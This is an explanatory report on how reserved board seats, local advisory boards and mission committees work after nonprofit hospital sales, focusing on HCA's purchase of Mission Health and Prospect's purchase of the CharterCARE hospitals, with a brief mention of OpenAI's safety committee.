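# Reserved board seats, local advisory boards and mission committees after nonprofit conversions: the hospital record and OpenAI's safety committee

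## What seats, advisory boards and mission committees are meant to do after a sale

A conversion transfers a nonprofit's business or assets to for-profit ownership or control. In the United States, this typically happens when a for-profit chain buys a community hospital. State officials review many of these sales and often allow them only on conditions, which are promises the parties must make in return for the state approving, or not opposing, the deal. Some conditions concern money or medical services. Others keep a local body in place after the sale: an advisory board of residents, seats on the new owner's board for a community organisation, or a committee charged with the hospital's old mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used a similar device in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business and agreed to keep a safety committee on the board of the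 nonprofit that appoints the business's directors.

### Why the sale of a hospital needs a regulator

A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders. Its trustees hold its assets, which often began as gifts, for a charitable purpose. *Lessons Learned from HCA's Purchase of Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina* (Hall, 2025) traces the hospital to four women who sold flowers in the street in 1885 to pay for a place to treat the sick poor. Its sale in 2019 to HCA Healthcare, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, netted $1.5 billion. No private person had a claim to that money, and there was no shareholder to object if the board had sold too cheaply or to a friend.

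A nonprofit hospital has no owner, so the state attorney general acts in an owner's place. Under charitable trust law, which Consumer Reports' *Keeping the Trust* (2013) traces back centuries, a charity owes the public a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit) to stay true to its mission, and the attorney general oversees that duty. When a for-profit company buys a nonprofit hospital, the attorney general will therefore want the company to pay fair market value, and will want the money to endow a foundation with purposes as close as possible to the hospital's. This successor foundation may also hold the right to enforce the sale contract. By 2013, conversions had put more than $16 billion into such foundations.

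A fair price protects the nonprofit's money but not the hospital's services. The foundation can make grants, but the buyer now runs the emergency room, which in many towns is the only one. Several states have therefore passed conversion statutes that cover the hospital's future services as well as the price.

California's law is among the stronger ones. Under the state's *Corporations Code*, a nonprofit needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells a material part of a hospital's assets to a for-profit company. The attorney general must hold a public meeting in the hospital's county and has 90 days to decide, with one possible 45-day extension. The attorney general considers, among other things, whether the price is fair, whether any private person gains improperly, whether the planned use of the proceeds fits the charitable trust, and how the sale will affect local access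 to care. A change of board members that shifts voting control also counts as a transfer, so a buyer cannot avoid review by taking over the board instead of buying the assets.

In Rhode Island, the attorney general reviews hospital conversions using 37 criteria from the Rhode Island General Assembly's *The Hospital Conversions Act*, including whether the successor foundation's board will be independent of the new hospital. The state health department reviews the effect on patients. The General Assembly also wrote standard conditions for for-profit buyers, and the director of health must give reasons for leaving any of them out. The first condition is that each converted hospital have a governing body whose members include unpaid, independent residents of Rhode Island. The text doesn't specify how many such residents there must be or who chooses them.

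Regulators in other states have less power. Pennsylvania's attorney general reviews hospital sales under a protocol that never became law. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2023) acknowledged that it has to sue parties that decline to cooperate. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care* describes the attorney general's authority over nonprofit asset transfers as "limited". The Center for American Progress counted 15 states whose attorneys general had no statutory power to review or approve health care mergers and acquisitions.

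Even officials with the power to refuse a deal often prefer to approve it with conditions. In 2023 Montague, Davison and colleagues, in *Considerations for state-imposed conditions on healthcare provider transactions*, reviewed more than 80 decisions in which officials from 12 states had attached conditions to health care deals. They give mostly practical reasons for this preference. A hospital may be failing, and the sale may be its best chance of staying open. The regulator may lack the money to fight in court, or the statute may not allow a refusal on the ground that worries the regulator most.

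### Why the promises are hard to police

A regulator has the most bargaining power before the deal closes, when the buyer still needs something from the state, and far less afterwards. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *State Action to Oversee Consolidation of Health Care Providers* points out that health care deals are notoriously difficult to unwind. A threat to cancel the sale is therefore rarely credible.

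Only supervision remains, and it costs money and takes expertise that many states lack, according to Montague and colleagues. The owner also holds the records, and its own employees write the annual compliance report that the regulator reads. Assurances given before the sale may prove unreliable. According to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Decision* (2024), a chain won approval to buy two hospitals in 2014 after describing a large dividend to its main investor as a one-time event, but its owners and investors then took out hundreds of millions of dollars in 2018.

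Most conditions also expire. Montague and colleagues quote a Massachusetts judge who rejected a proposed settlement over a hospital merger and compared its conditions to "a band-aid on a gaping wound". That case was about market power and prices, but an owner can wait out any condition that expires.

The law provides remedies for a breach once somebody notices it. California's attorney general can ask a court for specific performance (an order to do what the condition requires, rather than pay damages) and can recover legal fees. Rhode Island's can go straight to the superior court. But someone still has to find out, preferably in advance, that a ward is closing or the charity care policy is changing. The practical case for a local body is that its members use the hospital or know people who work there, cost little, and remain after the officials who negotiated the deal have moved on. If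 the contract gives them a vote on certain decisions, the owner must also bring those decisions to them first, so the regulator doesn't have to discover the breach afterwards.

### Three forms, and two neighbours

A local advisory board is a group of local people attached to the converted hospital, with a right to advise the owner. Some boards also have consent rights, which make listed decisions invalid unless the board agrees to them. These powers usually come from the asset purchase agreement, the contract of sale that sets out many of the conditions. The board sits outside the company's chain of command and has only the powers the contract gives it.

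A reserved seat is a place on the owner's governing board that a community body, a town or a nonprofit has the right to fill. The person in the seat can see board papers, question executives and vote. An outside adviser cannot count on being able to do any of these. But one director on a board of nine needs support from others to win a contested vote. The seat's influence also depends on which board it is on. A chain commonly holds each hospital through a subsidiary, and a seat on the subsidiary's board carries no vote on the parent company's decisions about budgets or closures.

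A mission committee is meant to protect the organisation's original purpose, such as the religious rules of a Catholic hospital or, at OpenAI, the safety of its AI systems. It may belong to the new owner's board or to a nonprofit that survives the transaction. Its members need not come from the town or speak for anyone in it, whereas reserved seats and local advisory boards are meant to represent a constituency.

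The same deals often include two other bodies, an independent monitor and a successor foundation. The monitor is an outside firm that checks whether the owner meets the contract's conditions and reports to the regulator. If the owner makes a harmful decision that no condition forbids, the monitor has nothing to report, but an advisory board can still object. The successor foundation has money, staff and sometimes the right to sue, but no role in running the hospital.

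A single sale can include all of these. When the North Carolina Department of Justice (2019) agreed not to oppose the Mission sale, its letter provided for local advisory boards, an independent monitor and a successor foundation, Dogwood Health Trust. HCA needed the consent of both the monitor and the local advisory board to use an exception to its promise to keep the smaller hospitals open. HCA employees could not sit on the foundation's board. When the state later sued over the contract, the North Carolina Attorney General filed the *Complaint* (2023) "on behalf of and in the name of" Dogwood. This shows that one party can notice a problem, another can act on it and a third can hold the legal claim.

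### Whom an appointed director serves

Under corporate law, a director owes fiduciary duties to the company as a whole, no matter who chose the director, so a town that wins a reserved seat may not get the representative it expects. Lawyers call a director a "constituency director" if a particular owner or group put them on the board and expects them to serve its interests. The courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have consistently rejected the idea.

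The Delaware judge J. Travis Laster (2026) gives the fullest recent statement in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc*. About eighty friends-and-family investors had put roughly $90 million into a maker of biodegradable packaging in return for a special class of stock. Their agreement let holders of that class name one director, and the company could not change the class's rights without that director's vote. This reserved seat with a consent right looks strong on paper. According to the investors, their director then voted with the rest of the board for a series of transactions that weakened their position. By 2023, a ninth version of the agreement had removed both their protections and the seat.

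The investors asked the court to read six unwritten terms into the contract, among them that their director had to act in their interests and that the seat had to continue. Laster refused all six. On the director's loyalty, the contract was silent, and silence left the ordinary law of directors' duties in place. A contractual duty to the investors on top of a fiduciary duty to the company would also have left the director serving two masters whose interests could easily part ways. As for the seat, the agreement allowed amendments and nothing in it protected the seat from being amended away. (A separate ruling the next month let some of the investors' claims for breach of fiduciary duty go forward.)

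A director who does take orders from the appointing body risks being sued. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) describes a case in which an investor had placed one of its employees on a three-member board. The company alleged that he delayed and eventually prevented urgently needed financing because he would not act without the investor's approval, and that he gave the investor confidential material about its competitors. The company said the lack of financing forced it to shut down. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, but it allowed claims against both the director and the investor to proceed. In another case, the court found after a trial that outside directors had done nothing wrong by consulting the shareholders who appointed them and taking their concerns into account. A director may therefore listen to the appointing body and agree with it, provided that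 the director honestly believes the course is good for the whole company.

These disputes were between investors. A town or a charity is in a somewhat different position, but this seems unlikely to change the basic duty. Laster cites an American Bar Association guide for directors that applies the same standard to directors whom a union or a creditor has placed on a board.

Stockholders can avoid this problem by holding the veto themselves, under a contract with the company, instead of giving it to their director. Mayer Brown advises that this is usually better. In the Footprint case, another investor, ZenCap, had its own right to block the 2023 financing. To get ZenCap's consent, the company agreed to spend $10 million buying back some of ZenCap's shares and to improve the terms of the rest. The friends-and-family investors relied on a director for protection and had no consent right of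 their own to bargain with.

The duty also depends on what kind of organisation the board governs. Directors of a nonprofit serve its charitable mission. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not maximise value for stockholders. According to Wachtell Lipton's (2026) summary of the ruling, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

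### Six questions to ask of any such body

Two bodies with the same title can have very different powers. The questions below help identify the differences. The examples involve an invented hospital, Alder Falls General, and the invented chain that bought it.

1. Who appoints and removes its members? A body whose members depend on the owner for their places will find it hard to oppose the owner. At Alder Falls, the chain picks all nine members of the advisory board and can dismiss any of them without giving a reason.

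2. What information must it receive? A right to be consulted is worth little if the papers arrive after the decision. The Alder Falls board gets a yearly slide show on patient numbers and reads about the closure of the maternity ward in the newspaper.

3. Which decisions need its consent? The exact wording matters a good deal, because an owner can often reach the same result by a route that is not on the list. The chain needs the board's agreement to close Alder Falls General, but not to move its surgeons to another town.

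4. Who pays for its staff and lawyers? Rhode Island makes the buyer pay the state's monitoring costs, with the money in escrow, but its standard condition on local governing bodies provides no budget for the unpaid residents who sit on them. When the Alder Falls board wants to know whether the chain has broken the contract, the only lawyer it can ask works for the chain.

5. Who can sue if the owner ignores it? The legal term is standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court, and it may belong to the attorney general or the successor foundation and not to the body itself. The chain skips a vote that the contract requires, and the Alder Falls board can do no more than write to the foundation and ask it to sue.

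6. When do its powers end? Rhode Island's statutory monitoring lasts five years, up from three in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *2016 Rhode Island General Laws* (2016), while other conditions run for ten years or have no end date. The consent right at Alder Falls lapses on the tenth anniversary of the sale, and the chain announces the closure a month later.

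## Mission Health and HCA: local boards that can consent to closures

Mission Health was financially sound when its trustees decided to sell it. Its main hospital, in Asheville, has 815 beds and the only Level II trauma centre in western North Carolina. The system also ran five hospitals of 25 to 30 beds each, mostly in the surrounding rural counties. According to Hall, the trustees doubted that an independent system could keep up its quality and range of services for long, and their doubts grew after Mission tried and failed in 2017 to get higher payment rates from the insurer Blue Cross. They signed an agreement with HCA on 30 August 2018, and the sale closed on 31 January 2019 for about $1.5 billion.

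The small towns were especially nervous. Tosczak and Biba reported in North Carolina Health News in November 2018 that the mayors of Highlands and Franklin made a round trip of nearly 700 miles to meet the attorney general's staff in Raleigh. The mayor of Highlands, Patrick Taylor, feared that residents would have to drive 80 miles to Asheville if the town lost its 24-bed hospital. Rural services were also at risk under nonprofit ownership, as Mission had stopped delivering babies at its Spruce Pine hospital before the sale.

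### What the attorney general changed

Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, had narrow legal grounds for making demands. State law gave him 30 days to review the sale, with a possible 30 more. According to the attorney general's later complaint against HCA, the review covered the price and the charitable use of the proceeds, and Stein found both in order. He still feared that HCA would cut services, so he required further promises in exchange for not objecting.

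The agreement created one advisory board for the Asheville hospital and one for each of the five local hospitals. The main changes that affected these boards appear in two North Carolina Department of Justice documents: *Key terms before and after Attorney General's Office negotiations* and Stein's non-objection letter, *Proposed asset transfer by Mission Health System, Inc* (2019).

| Subject | Agreement of August 2018 | Signed agreement of January 2019 |
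|---|---|---|
| Listed services at the five local hospitals | HCA must keep them for five years | HCA must keep them for ten years |
| Ending a listed service early at a local hospital, or closing the hospital | The local advisory board must consent | The local advisory board and the independent monitor must both consent |
| Ending a listed service early in Asheville | The Asheville advisory board must consent, for ten years | No change |
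| Making the charity care policy less generous | The hospital's advisory board must consent | The advisory board and the monitor must both consent |
| Who can enforce these promises | Mission or Dogwood Health Trust, the successor foundation | The attorney general too, in Dogwood's name, if Dogwood has not acted within 40 days of a notice |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration | The North Carolina Business Court |

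HCA can also stop a service without anyone's consent if an event outside its control (force majeure) makes the service impossible or commercially unreasonable. Stein narrowed this exception. If HCA blames a government decision, it must generally show at least two years of material losses that it did not expect at the time of the sale. If it blames the economy, a national recession must also have caused three years of losses.

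The first version of the contract named most services at the local hospitals, such as "Surgical Services", without defining them. Stein obtained definitions, but some are much stronger than others. The hospital in Marion must be able to perform a caesarean within 30 minutes of deciding on one. At the other four, "Emergency Services" means that staff can start life-saving measures "at a first-aid level of response", day or night. HCA sets the level of surgery at each local hospital "in its reasonable discretion", and what counts as reasonable depends partly on the safety and quality of surgery at similar HCA hospitals. Under that definition, HCA could cut much of a local hospital's surgery without needing anyone's consent.

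Stein did not change the clause on Asheville, section 7.13(a), or its list of services, according to the N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). HCA therefore needs one consent to end a service at the Asheville hospital, the region's largest, but two consents to end a service at a 25-bed hospital. The later lawsuit concerns only Asheville.

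### Counting the votes

Under section 7.13(b) of the signed agreement, HCA "shall not discontinue" the listed services at a local hospital for ten years unless both the applicable Local Advisory Board and the Independent Monitor consent in writing. Section 7.13(c) applies the same rule to closing a hospital.

Under the August 2018 version, as Tosczak and Biba described it, each hospital's board would have eight members, four appointed by HCA and four by Mission. To end a service or close the hospital, HCA would need the votes of three of the four members on each side. The attorney general's complaint confirms that the signed agreement kept the eight seats and the even split for the Asheville board, with Dogwood appointing the community's four members. The three-of-four rule is less certain because it comes from the earlier version. Stein's letter lists no change to it, so it probably survived.

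If a closure needs votes from at least three of the board's four community members, two of them can block it. A proposal backed by all four of HCA's appointees and two community members would fail despite having six of the eight votes, while six votes split three and three would be enough. Under an ordinary majority, HCA's four appointees would need to win over only one community member instead of three.

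HCA also needs the consent in writing, so its promise stands if a board never meets or can't agree. The effect of vacancies is less clear. If consent always requires three votes from each side, two vacancies among the community's seats make it impossible. If consent requires only a majority of the people serving, two community members could be enough to release HCA.

The community's seats do not belong to the towns. Dogwood fills them, and Dogwood's own independence was in doubt at first: of the first nine directors it announced, eight had served on Mission's board or on the boards of Mission's hospitals. Stein tried to fix this at the level of the foundation. Besides keeping HCA's employees off its board, Dogwood agreed to exclude anyone with a material business relationship with HCA, to include directors from each region with a local hospital, and to have no more than four directors from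 any one county by 2021. Even so, a Highlands resident who opposes a closure depends on board members chosen by a regional foundation, whose directors the town did not elect either. (At HCA's New Hampshire hospitals the local people are trustees.)

### The same vote can release HCA

Section 7.13 allows the local board to waive HCA's promise. Once the board consents, along with the monitor where the contract requires it, HCA is no longer bound by the promise and the attorney general cannot enforce it. In Asheville, where the monitor has no vote, three of Dogwood's appointees and three of HCA's could let HCA end trauma care for the whole region.

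Before the sale, Tosczak and Biba reported that the contract would let HCA end services or close hospitals before the promised period was over, if the local board agreed. Mission's spokeswoman, Rowena Buffett Timms, replied that hospitals sometimes need to change or drop services to maintain the quality of care, and that only the local board could approve or veto such a change. Both descriptions of the clause were correct. During the negotiations, Mission's chief executive, Ron Paulus, had written in an email to HCA that everyone at Mission had understood that the hospital would carry on as they knew it for at least ten years "unless the Advisory Board agrees otherwise".

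There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because nobody in 2019 could know which services would still have enough patients and doctors in 2028, and some body needs the power to release HCA from an obsolete promise. Local people seem better placed to judge this than a court. But a large company can put a lot of pressure on a few volunteers, for instance by telling them that the hospital will get a new building only if they agree to give up the maternity ward. Requiring the monitor's consent as well makes this harder, although HCA has some influence over the choice of monitor. Dogwood obtained the consent of both HCA and the attorney general before appointing a new monitor in 2024, according to Our Local Community Online's *Dogwood Health Trust Announces Independent Monitor To Oversee HCA*.

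The Asheville board keeps its consent right after the ten-year mark in 2029, but HCA will then have another way to end a listed service without the board's consent. It may do so if a "Contingency" occurs, such as a shortage of qualified doctors, a significant fall in patient numbers or a change in what the community needs. HCA must notify the Dogwood foundation and keep the service going until the two agree that the contingency is real, so it needs the foundation's agreement instead of the advisory board's.

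### What the boards did

The advisory boards barely figure in the dispute over the hospital. The Business Court's 55-page order of July 2026 mentions the Asheville board only where it quotes the contract and Paulus's emails, and it refers to no member, meeting or vote. The board very likely did not consent to any of the disputed changes, since consent would have been a strong defence and HCA's arguments in the order do not include it. It is much harder to establish who the members were, how often they met and whether HCA ever asked them for anything. No public statement by a member has played a visible part in the dispute.

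The local hospitals' boards may have had little to vote on. All five hospitals were still part of the system when Hall published his study in January 2025, six years after the sale. The boards' veto may have helped to deter closures, but HCA had other reasons to keep the hospitals open. It had stated in the contract that it did not intend to sell or close any of them within ten years, and Dogwood and the hospitals' own regional foundations had the right to bid for any hospital that HCA wanted to give up. The record doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

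HCA closed one facility in Asheville, a long-term acute care hospital called Asheville Specialty Hospital. Residents asked state officials whether this broke the agreement. Asheville Watchdog's *Mission Tries to Retain Beds It Gave up* explained that it did not, because the contract let HCA end that service at any time after the first two years. HCA therefore did not need the advisory board's consent.

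Most of the public opposition came from people with no formal role. Hall describes an open letter from seven state and local government leaders a year after the sale, another from more than 60 members of the clergy, and one in late 2023 from more than 100 doctors, including seven former Mission board members and nine former clinical chiefs. The doctors complained that HCA had "little to no interest" in working with physicians or community leaders on quality problems. That complaint, coming from former board members and clinical chiefs, suggests that the advisory boards were not a useful channel to HCA.

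### Why emergency and cancer care never came to a vote

The Asheville board has a vote only if HCA wants to "discontinue" a listed service, so it has no vote if care gets much worse but the service continues. HCA maintained that it had not discontinued any services.

The state's case about the emergency department mainly concerns nurse staffing. A nurse testified that before the sale each emergency nurse had three patients, and that by December 2023 the usual number was four, plus patients in the hallways. In a processing area that HCA had added, one or two nurses might be responsible for 20 to 40 people. Another employee testified that on some mornings no nurse was available there. According to the complaint, one county had stopped sending ambulances to Mission because its crews waited so long to hand over patients, and paramedics elsewhere had started cleaning emergency rooms to speed things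 up. HCA denies the state's allegations and attributes variations in staffing to the coronavirus pandemic.

The cancer service shrank as doctors left. A contracted group of oncologists ended its relationship with the hospital, and then the last oncologist the hospital employed resigned. Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and ten in December 2023. HCA argues that the service continued, because an oncologist from another centre was on staff and could supervise a patient's first chemotherapy treatment. HCA also points out that it treated at least four patients with complex blood cancers in 2023. The state answers that those four were desperately ill exceptions, and that the hospital had stopped offering such treatment to patients in general.

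None of this had an obvious date on which HCA should have asked the board for permission. HCA made the initial decision about whether a change was large enough to need consent. The consent clause did not let the board declare that a service had ended in practice or demand that HCA hire more nurses.

The contract's negotiators could see this gap. Paulus wanted the list of protected services to be illustrative, so that it would cover roughly all the hospital's existing services. HCA insisted on a literal list, and Paulus gave in, writing that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal". A July 2018 draft of the list included the word "hematology", which covers blood cancers, but the final version did not. During the state's review, Jennifer Harrod, the lawyer who led it, told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. "That's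 not what the APA says", she wrote, referring to the asset purchase agreement, and she added that HCA said it would not have agreed to such a term.

The state did not change section 7.13(a), although it obtained numerical commitments elsewhere in the contract. For example, HCA had to build a psychiatric hospital in Asheville with 120 beds and could not use its discretion over the design to build fewer. Staffing is harder to specify in a contract than a bed count, but it is possible. The trauma standards in force at the time of the sale set a maximum of two patients per nurse in intensive care. If the contract had required the board's consent to exceed that ratio, HCA would have had to ask for it or risk an obvious breach.

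### The suit in Dogwood's name

On 31 October 2023, Stein notified Dogwood that he believed HCA was in breach, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Steins Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). The notice started the 40-day period in which Dogwood could act. On 14 December, Stein sued HCA on Dogwood's behalf. The advisory board is not a party to the case. Stein asked the court to declare that HCA had broken the contract by discontinuing emergency, trauma and cancer services, and to order HCA to provide them.

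HCA's defence relies on the wording of the agreement, which its lawyers told the court is "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required" (Jones, *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*). On this view, HCA breaks its promise only if it eliminates a listed service completely.

HCA could also cite the independent monitor, which had confirmed its compliance in the most recent review, its spokeswoman Nancy Lindell told WHQR (2023) on the day of the suit. That finding is of doubtful value, because earlier that year the North Carolina Attorney General's Office had complained to the monitor, Gibbins Advisors, that it was not adequately monitoring HCA or responding to patients. The office's *AG letter to Ron Winters* (2023) also criticised the firm for not holding regular quarterly meetings with the state and Dogwood.

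Dogwood replaced the firm in April 2024 with Affiliated Monitors and gave the new monitor a wider brief, including more contact with the community. In its compliance report that year, HCA again said it had met or exceeded every commitment, according to Asheville Watchdog's *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*. This time Dogwood disagreed and, based on HCA's report and the new monitor's findings, told the attorney general that it planned to warn HCA of three possible breaches, Carolina Public Press reported. One concerned the emergency and cancer services that Stein had sued over about nine months earlier.

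Dogwood came to share the state's concerns only after the state had gone to court. Dogwood appoints half of the Asheville advisory board, chose the new monitor, and has the first right to enforce the contract, so all three safeguards depend to some extent on how active one foundation is. Of Stein's additions, only the attorney general's right to sue in Dogwood's name brought the dispute before a judge.

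### What the court has decided

Judge Julianna Theall Earp of the Business Court ruled on the main arguments on 27 July 2026. She found both sides' readings of "shall not discontinue" reasonable and left the choice for trial. The state argues that HCA must provide the listed services at or above their pre-sale level, and that a service has in effect ended if it becomes so poor that patients cannot or will not use it. It cites checklists, drawn up around the closing of the sale, in which HCA told managers to "continue services currently provided" in Asheville. HCA relies on the negotiations, in which Mission accepted a literal list, and on its lead negotiator's declaration that the list did not refer to any particular level or volume of service.

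The answer will also determine how much power the consent right gives the Asheville board. If the state is right, HCA needed the board's written consent before it let emergency or cancer care fall below the 2019 level, and two community members could have refused. If HCA is right, it can reduce a service to a handful of patients without the board's consent.

Earp settled the meaning of "provision" in the state's favour. HCA had argued that a hospital provides a service by making space, equipment and staff available to any doctor who chooses to use them. Under that reading, HCA could have claimed to provide cancer care in a department with no oncologists. Earp wrote that "if HCA wanted a different result, it should have said so", and held that HCA must actually make the services available to patients.

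Earp ruled for HCA on a smaller point, dismissing the claim that the hospital had failed to offer ear, nose and throat surgery consistently, because the state had identified no evidence for it. The rest of the emergency claim depends on whether care was "generally consistent" with the trauma programme of 2019. The hospital's former chief nursing officer testified that intensive care exceeded the nurse ratio less than four times a month in 2023. HCA considers that an acceptable deviation, and the hospital kept its trauma designation throughout the year. Earp noted that four times a month is 48 times a year, and that whoever decides the facts at trial could find this inconsistent with the standard.

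HCA also argued that Harrod's email should bar the state from arguing its reading of the contract. It claimed that the attorney general had known what the contract meant, had approved the sale anyway and could not now take the opposite view. Earp declined to bar the state's argument because it was unclear whether Stein had agreed with his subordinate's reading, or whether anyone had told HCA about it. HCA can raise the point again at trial.

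The case had no trial date as of the summer, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. Judge Earp is retiring, according to the headline of Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*. Federal inspectors have found the hospital's patients to be in "immediate jeopardy" four times in five years, most recently in January 2026. This is the most serious finding they can make, and unlike anything an advisory board can do, it can cost a hospital its Medicare and Medicaid funding.

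In October 2026 HCA disputed the state's authority to enforce the purchase agreement at all, according to Asheville Watchdog's *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026). State senator Julie Mayfield called the move "grasping at straws". The contract lets the attorney general enforce these promises only after proper notice to Dogwood, and the two sides were already arguing over whether Stein had given it. Earp did not rule on that question in July because neither side had raised it in its motion. If HCA won on the notice question, the state could lose the case without a court deciding whether the hospital had kept its promises.

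HCA also benefits from delay. Dogwood's lawyer, Rachel Ryan, told reporters in 2024 that the only remedy under the agreement is specific performance, Mountain Xpress reported. This means a court could order HCA to provide the services it promised, but HCA would owe nothing for the years in which it failed to provide them. The ten-year promise, the strongest version of HCA's obligation, expires at the end of January 2029.

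## CharterCARE and Prospect: half the board seats and a 15 percent stake

At Mission, the community's representatives were outside HCA and could vote on only a few listed decisions. A Rhode Island nonprofit kept far more rights on paper when it sold two hospitals to the for-profit chain Prospect Medical Holdings in 2014. It held 15 percent of the new hospital company, filled half the seats on its board, and could sell its stake at an appraised price if the partnership went badly. The nonprofit began trying to use those rights in 2018, and most of the dispute was about whether Prospect had to show it the accounts.

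### The 2014 sale

The hospitals were Roger Williams Medical Center, with 220 beds in Providence, and Our Lady of Fatima, with 278 beds in North Providence. They had combined under one nonprofit parent in 2009 to stem their losses. The losses continued, the buildings aged, and in 2011 the parent began looking for a partner with capital. This history comes from the Rhode Island attorney general's 2021 decision, an exhibit to *The Attorney General's Petition to Enforce Decision Under the Hospital Conversions Act*. The sale to Prospect closed on 20 June 2014.

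The old parent survived as CharterCARE Community Board, which was a nonprofit corporation and not a board of local residents. It held a 15 percent stake in a new joint company, Prospect CharterCARE, which owned both hospitals. Thomas Hemmendinger, a lawyer whom a court later put in charge of the Community Board, described its rights in his *Liquidating Receiver's Petition for Instructions Regarding Independent Counsel* (2020). The joint company had eight directors. The Community Board appointed four, called the Category A directors, and a Prospect subsidiary appointed the other four, called the Category B directors. Prospect promised to contribute $50 million for certain capital projects by 20 June 2018, and if it fell short, the Community Board's stake would grow.

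The Community Board also had a put option, the right to make the Prospect subsidiary buy its stake. It could exercise the option at certain times by giving notice. The two sides would then negotiate the company's fair market value, according to a court filing by Prospect CharterCARE (2019). If that failed, each could hire an appraiser, and a third appraiser would join them.

These rights were designed to work together. The directors could check whether the promised money arrived, the stake would grow if it did not, and the put option provided a way to sell it. But each right depended on reliable information about what Prospect had spent.

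Peter Kilmartin, then attorney general, approved the sale in May 2014 with conditions of his own. Prospect's parent company had to guarantee the subsidiary's financial promises, the joint company had to report its capital spending every year, and Prospect had to give the attorney general any information he needed to check compliance. Kilmartin hired Affiliated Monitors, the firm Dogwood hired at Mission ten years later. The reports went to the state, and the Community Board had to rely on its own contract.

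### Who ran the hospitals

The operating agreement divided authority between the board and a "manager", which was Prospect or one of its affiliates, according to Hemmendinger's *Liquidating Receiver's Objection to the Prospect Entities' Motion* (2020). A Prospect subsidiary helped run the hospitals day to day, and the management fee averaged almost $7 million a year. The parent collected the joint company's receipts every day and decided which bills to pay and when.

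The community directors saw little of this. One of them, Joseph DiStefano, testified to the Rhode Island Attorney General that he had not seen a financial statement from the parent since perhaps 2014. Another, Edward Quinlan, said the board had no role in making sure Prospect gave the hospitals adequate resources. Even the joint company's chief financial officer had never seen the parent's accounts.

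The eight board seats were split evenly, so if an ordinary majority decided, each side could block a proposal but not pass one alone. The four community directors could have refused to approve a budget or a new loan if Prospect brought it to the board. They could not have replaced the manager, ordered an audit or made the company sue its own parent without the vote of at least one Prospect appointee. A tie left the existing arrangement in place, with Prospect's affiliate running the hospitals.

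The board had no control over the most important financial decisions. Prospect's parent board, which had no community directors, authorised the $457 million dividend in 2018. The attorney general's decision cites testimony about the dividends from DiStefano and another community director, Andrea Doyle, and calls "the absence of oversight by board members" concerning.

The hospitals also needed Prospect's money. The joint company lost $88.2 million between fiscal years 2015 and 2020, and its auditors repeatedly described it as financially dependent on its parent. On average, Prospect put in $14.7 million a year more than the hospitals earned, although that figure includes Prospect's management fee. Community directors who thought about opposing Prospect had to consider that it might not cover the next year's loss.

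The 15 percent stake, unlike the board seats, let the Community Board bring a derivative claim, which is a lawsuit that an owner files on the company's behalf when the company's own board will not. The advisory board in Asheville has no comparable right.

### How the stake came to belong to a pension plan

Before the sale, one of the old hospital companies ran a pension plan for its workers, which Prospect did not take over. In 2017 the plan was so short of money that the hospital company asked a court to put it into receivership and cut benefits by 40 percent. The court put a receiver, Stephen Del Sesto, in charge of the plan. In June 2018, on behalf of the pensioners, he sued the old hospital companies, Prospect, several Catholic organisations and others.

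The Community Board settled with him that August. It agreed to hold its stake in the joint company, and all the rights that came with it, in trust for the pension plan. In December 2019 the Community Board asked the court to wind it up, and in January 2020 the court appointed Hemmendinger as its liquidating receiver. The court ordered him to hold those interests "solely for the benefit of the Plan Receiver".

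This changed the purpose of the reserved seats. Hemmendinger, whose job was to recover money for pensioners, now had the right to choose half the directors of two hospitals. Those directors would still owe their duty to the hospital company, and he said he looked for people committed to the hospitals and their communities. But if Prospect offered a good price for the seats, his job gave him a strong reason to sell, even if patients in North Providence would have preferred that he keep them.

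### Two years of asking for the accounts

The deadline for the $50 million passed in June 2018. In September the Community Board asked Prospect how much it had contributed, since the amount affected the size of the stake and the decision whether to sell it. The board asked again in October and in January 2019. Writing for the two receivers in *Plan Receiver and Liquidating Receiver's Memorandum in Support of Their Motion*, Wistow, Sheehan and colleagues (2020) said that Prospect refused each request in whole or in part.

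Prospect gave a different explanation. Prospect CharterCARE told the court that it had asked only for a promise to keep its financial information confidential. The Community Board refused because it meant to share the information with Del Sesto, who was suing Prospect at the time.

The Community Board sued on 11 March 2019, in a case known as CCCB v. Lee after the Board's initials and Prospect's chief executive, Samuel Lee. The Community Board asked the court to make Prospect contribute the promised capital and open the company's books, and it claimed damages from the directors for breach of fiduciary duty. The defendants included the four Category A directors, who held the Community Board's own seats, but it left them on the board for another 16 months.

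The two sides at first avoided a ruling on access to the books by agreeing to a consent order on 25 April 2019. Prospect agreed to supply the financial information requested the previous autumn and to answer further reasonable requests within 15 days. The order also postponed the period in which the Community Board could use its put option, and the parties extended that period twice more.

The truce broke down over a list of questions that the Community Board's valuation expert had drawn up in August 2019. They asked for, among other things, a budget and forecast, a discussion of postponed repairs, and the hospitals' expected gains and losses of doctors. Prospect CharterCARE replied that it had already produced everything the consent order specifically listed, and argued that the expert's questions belonged to the formal appraisal. On the company's reading of the operating agreement, the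 Community Board was entitled to that information only after giving notice that it was selling, so it had to decide to sell before it could find out what its stake was worth.

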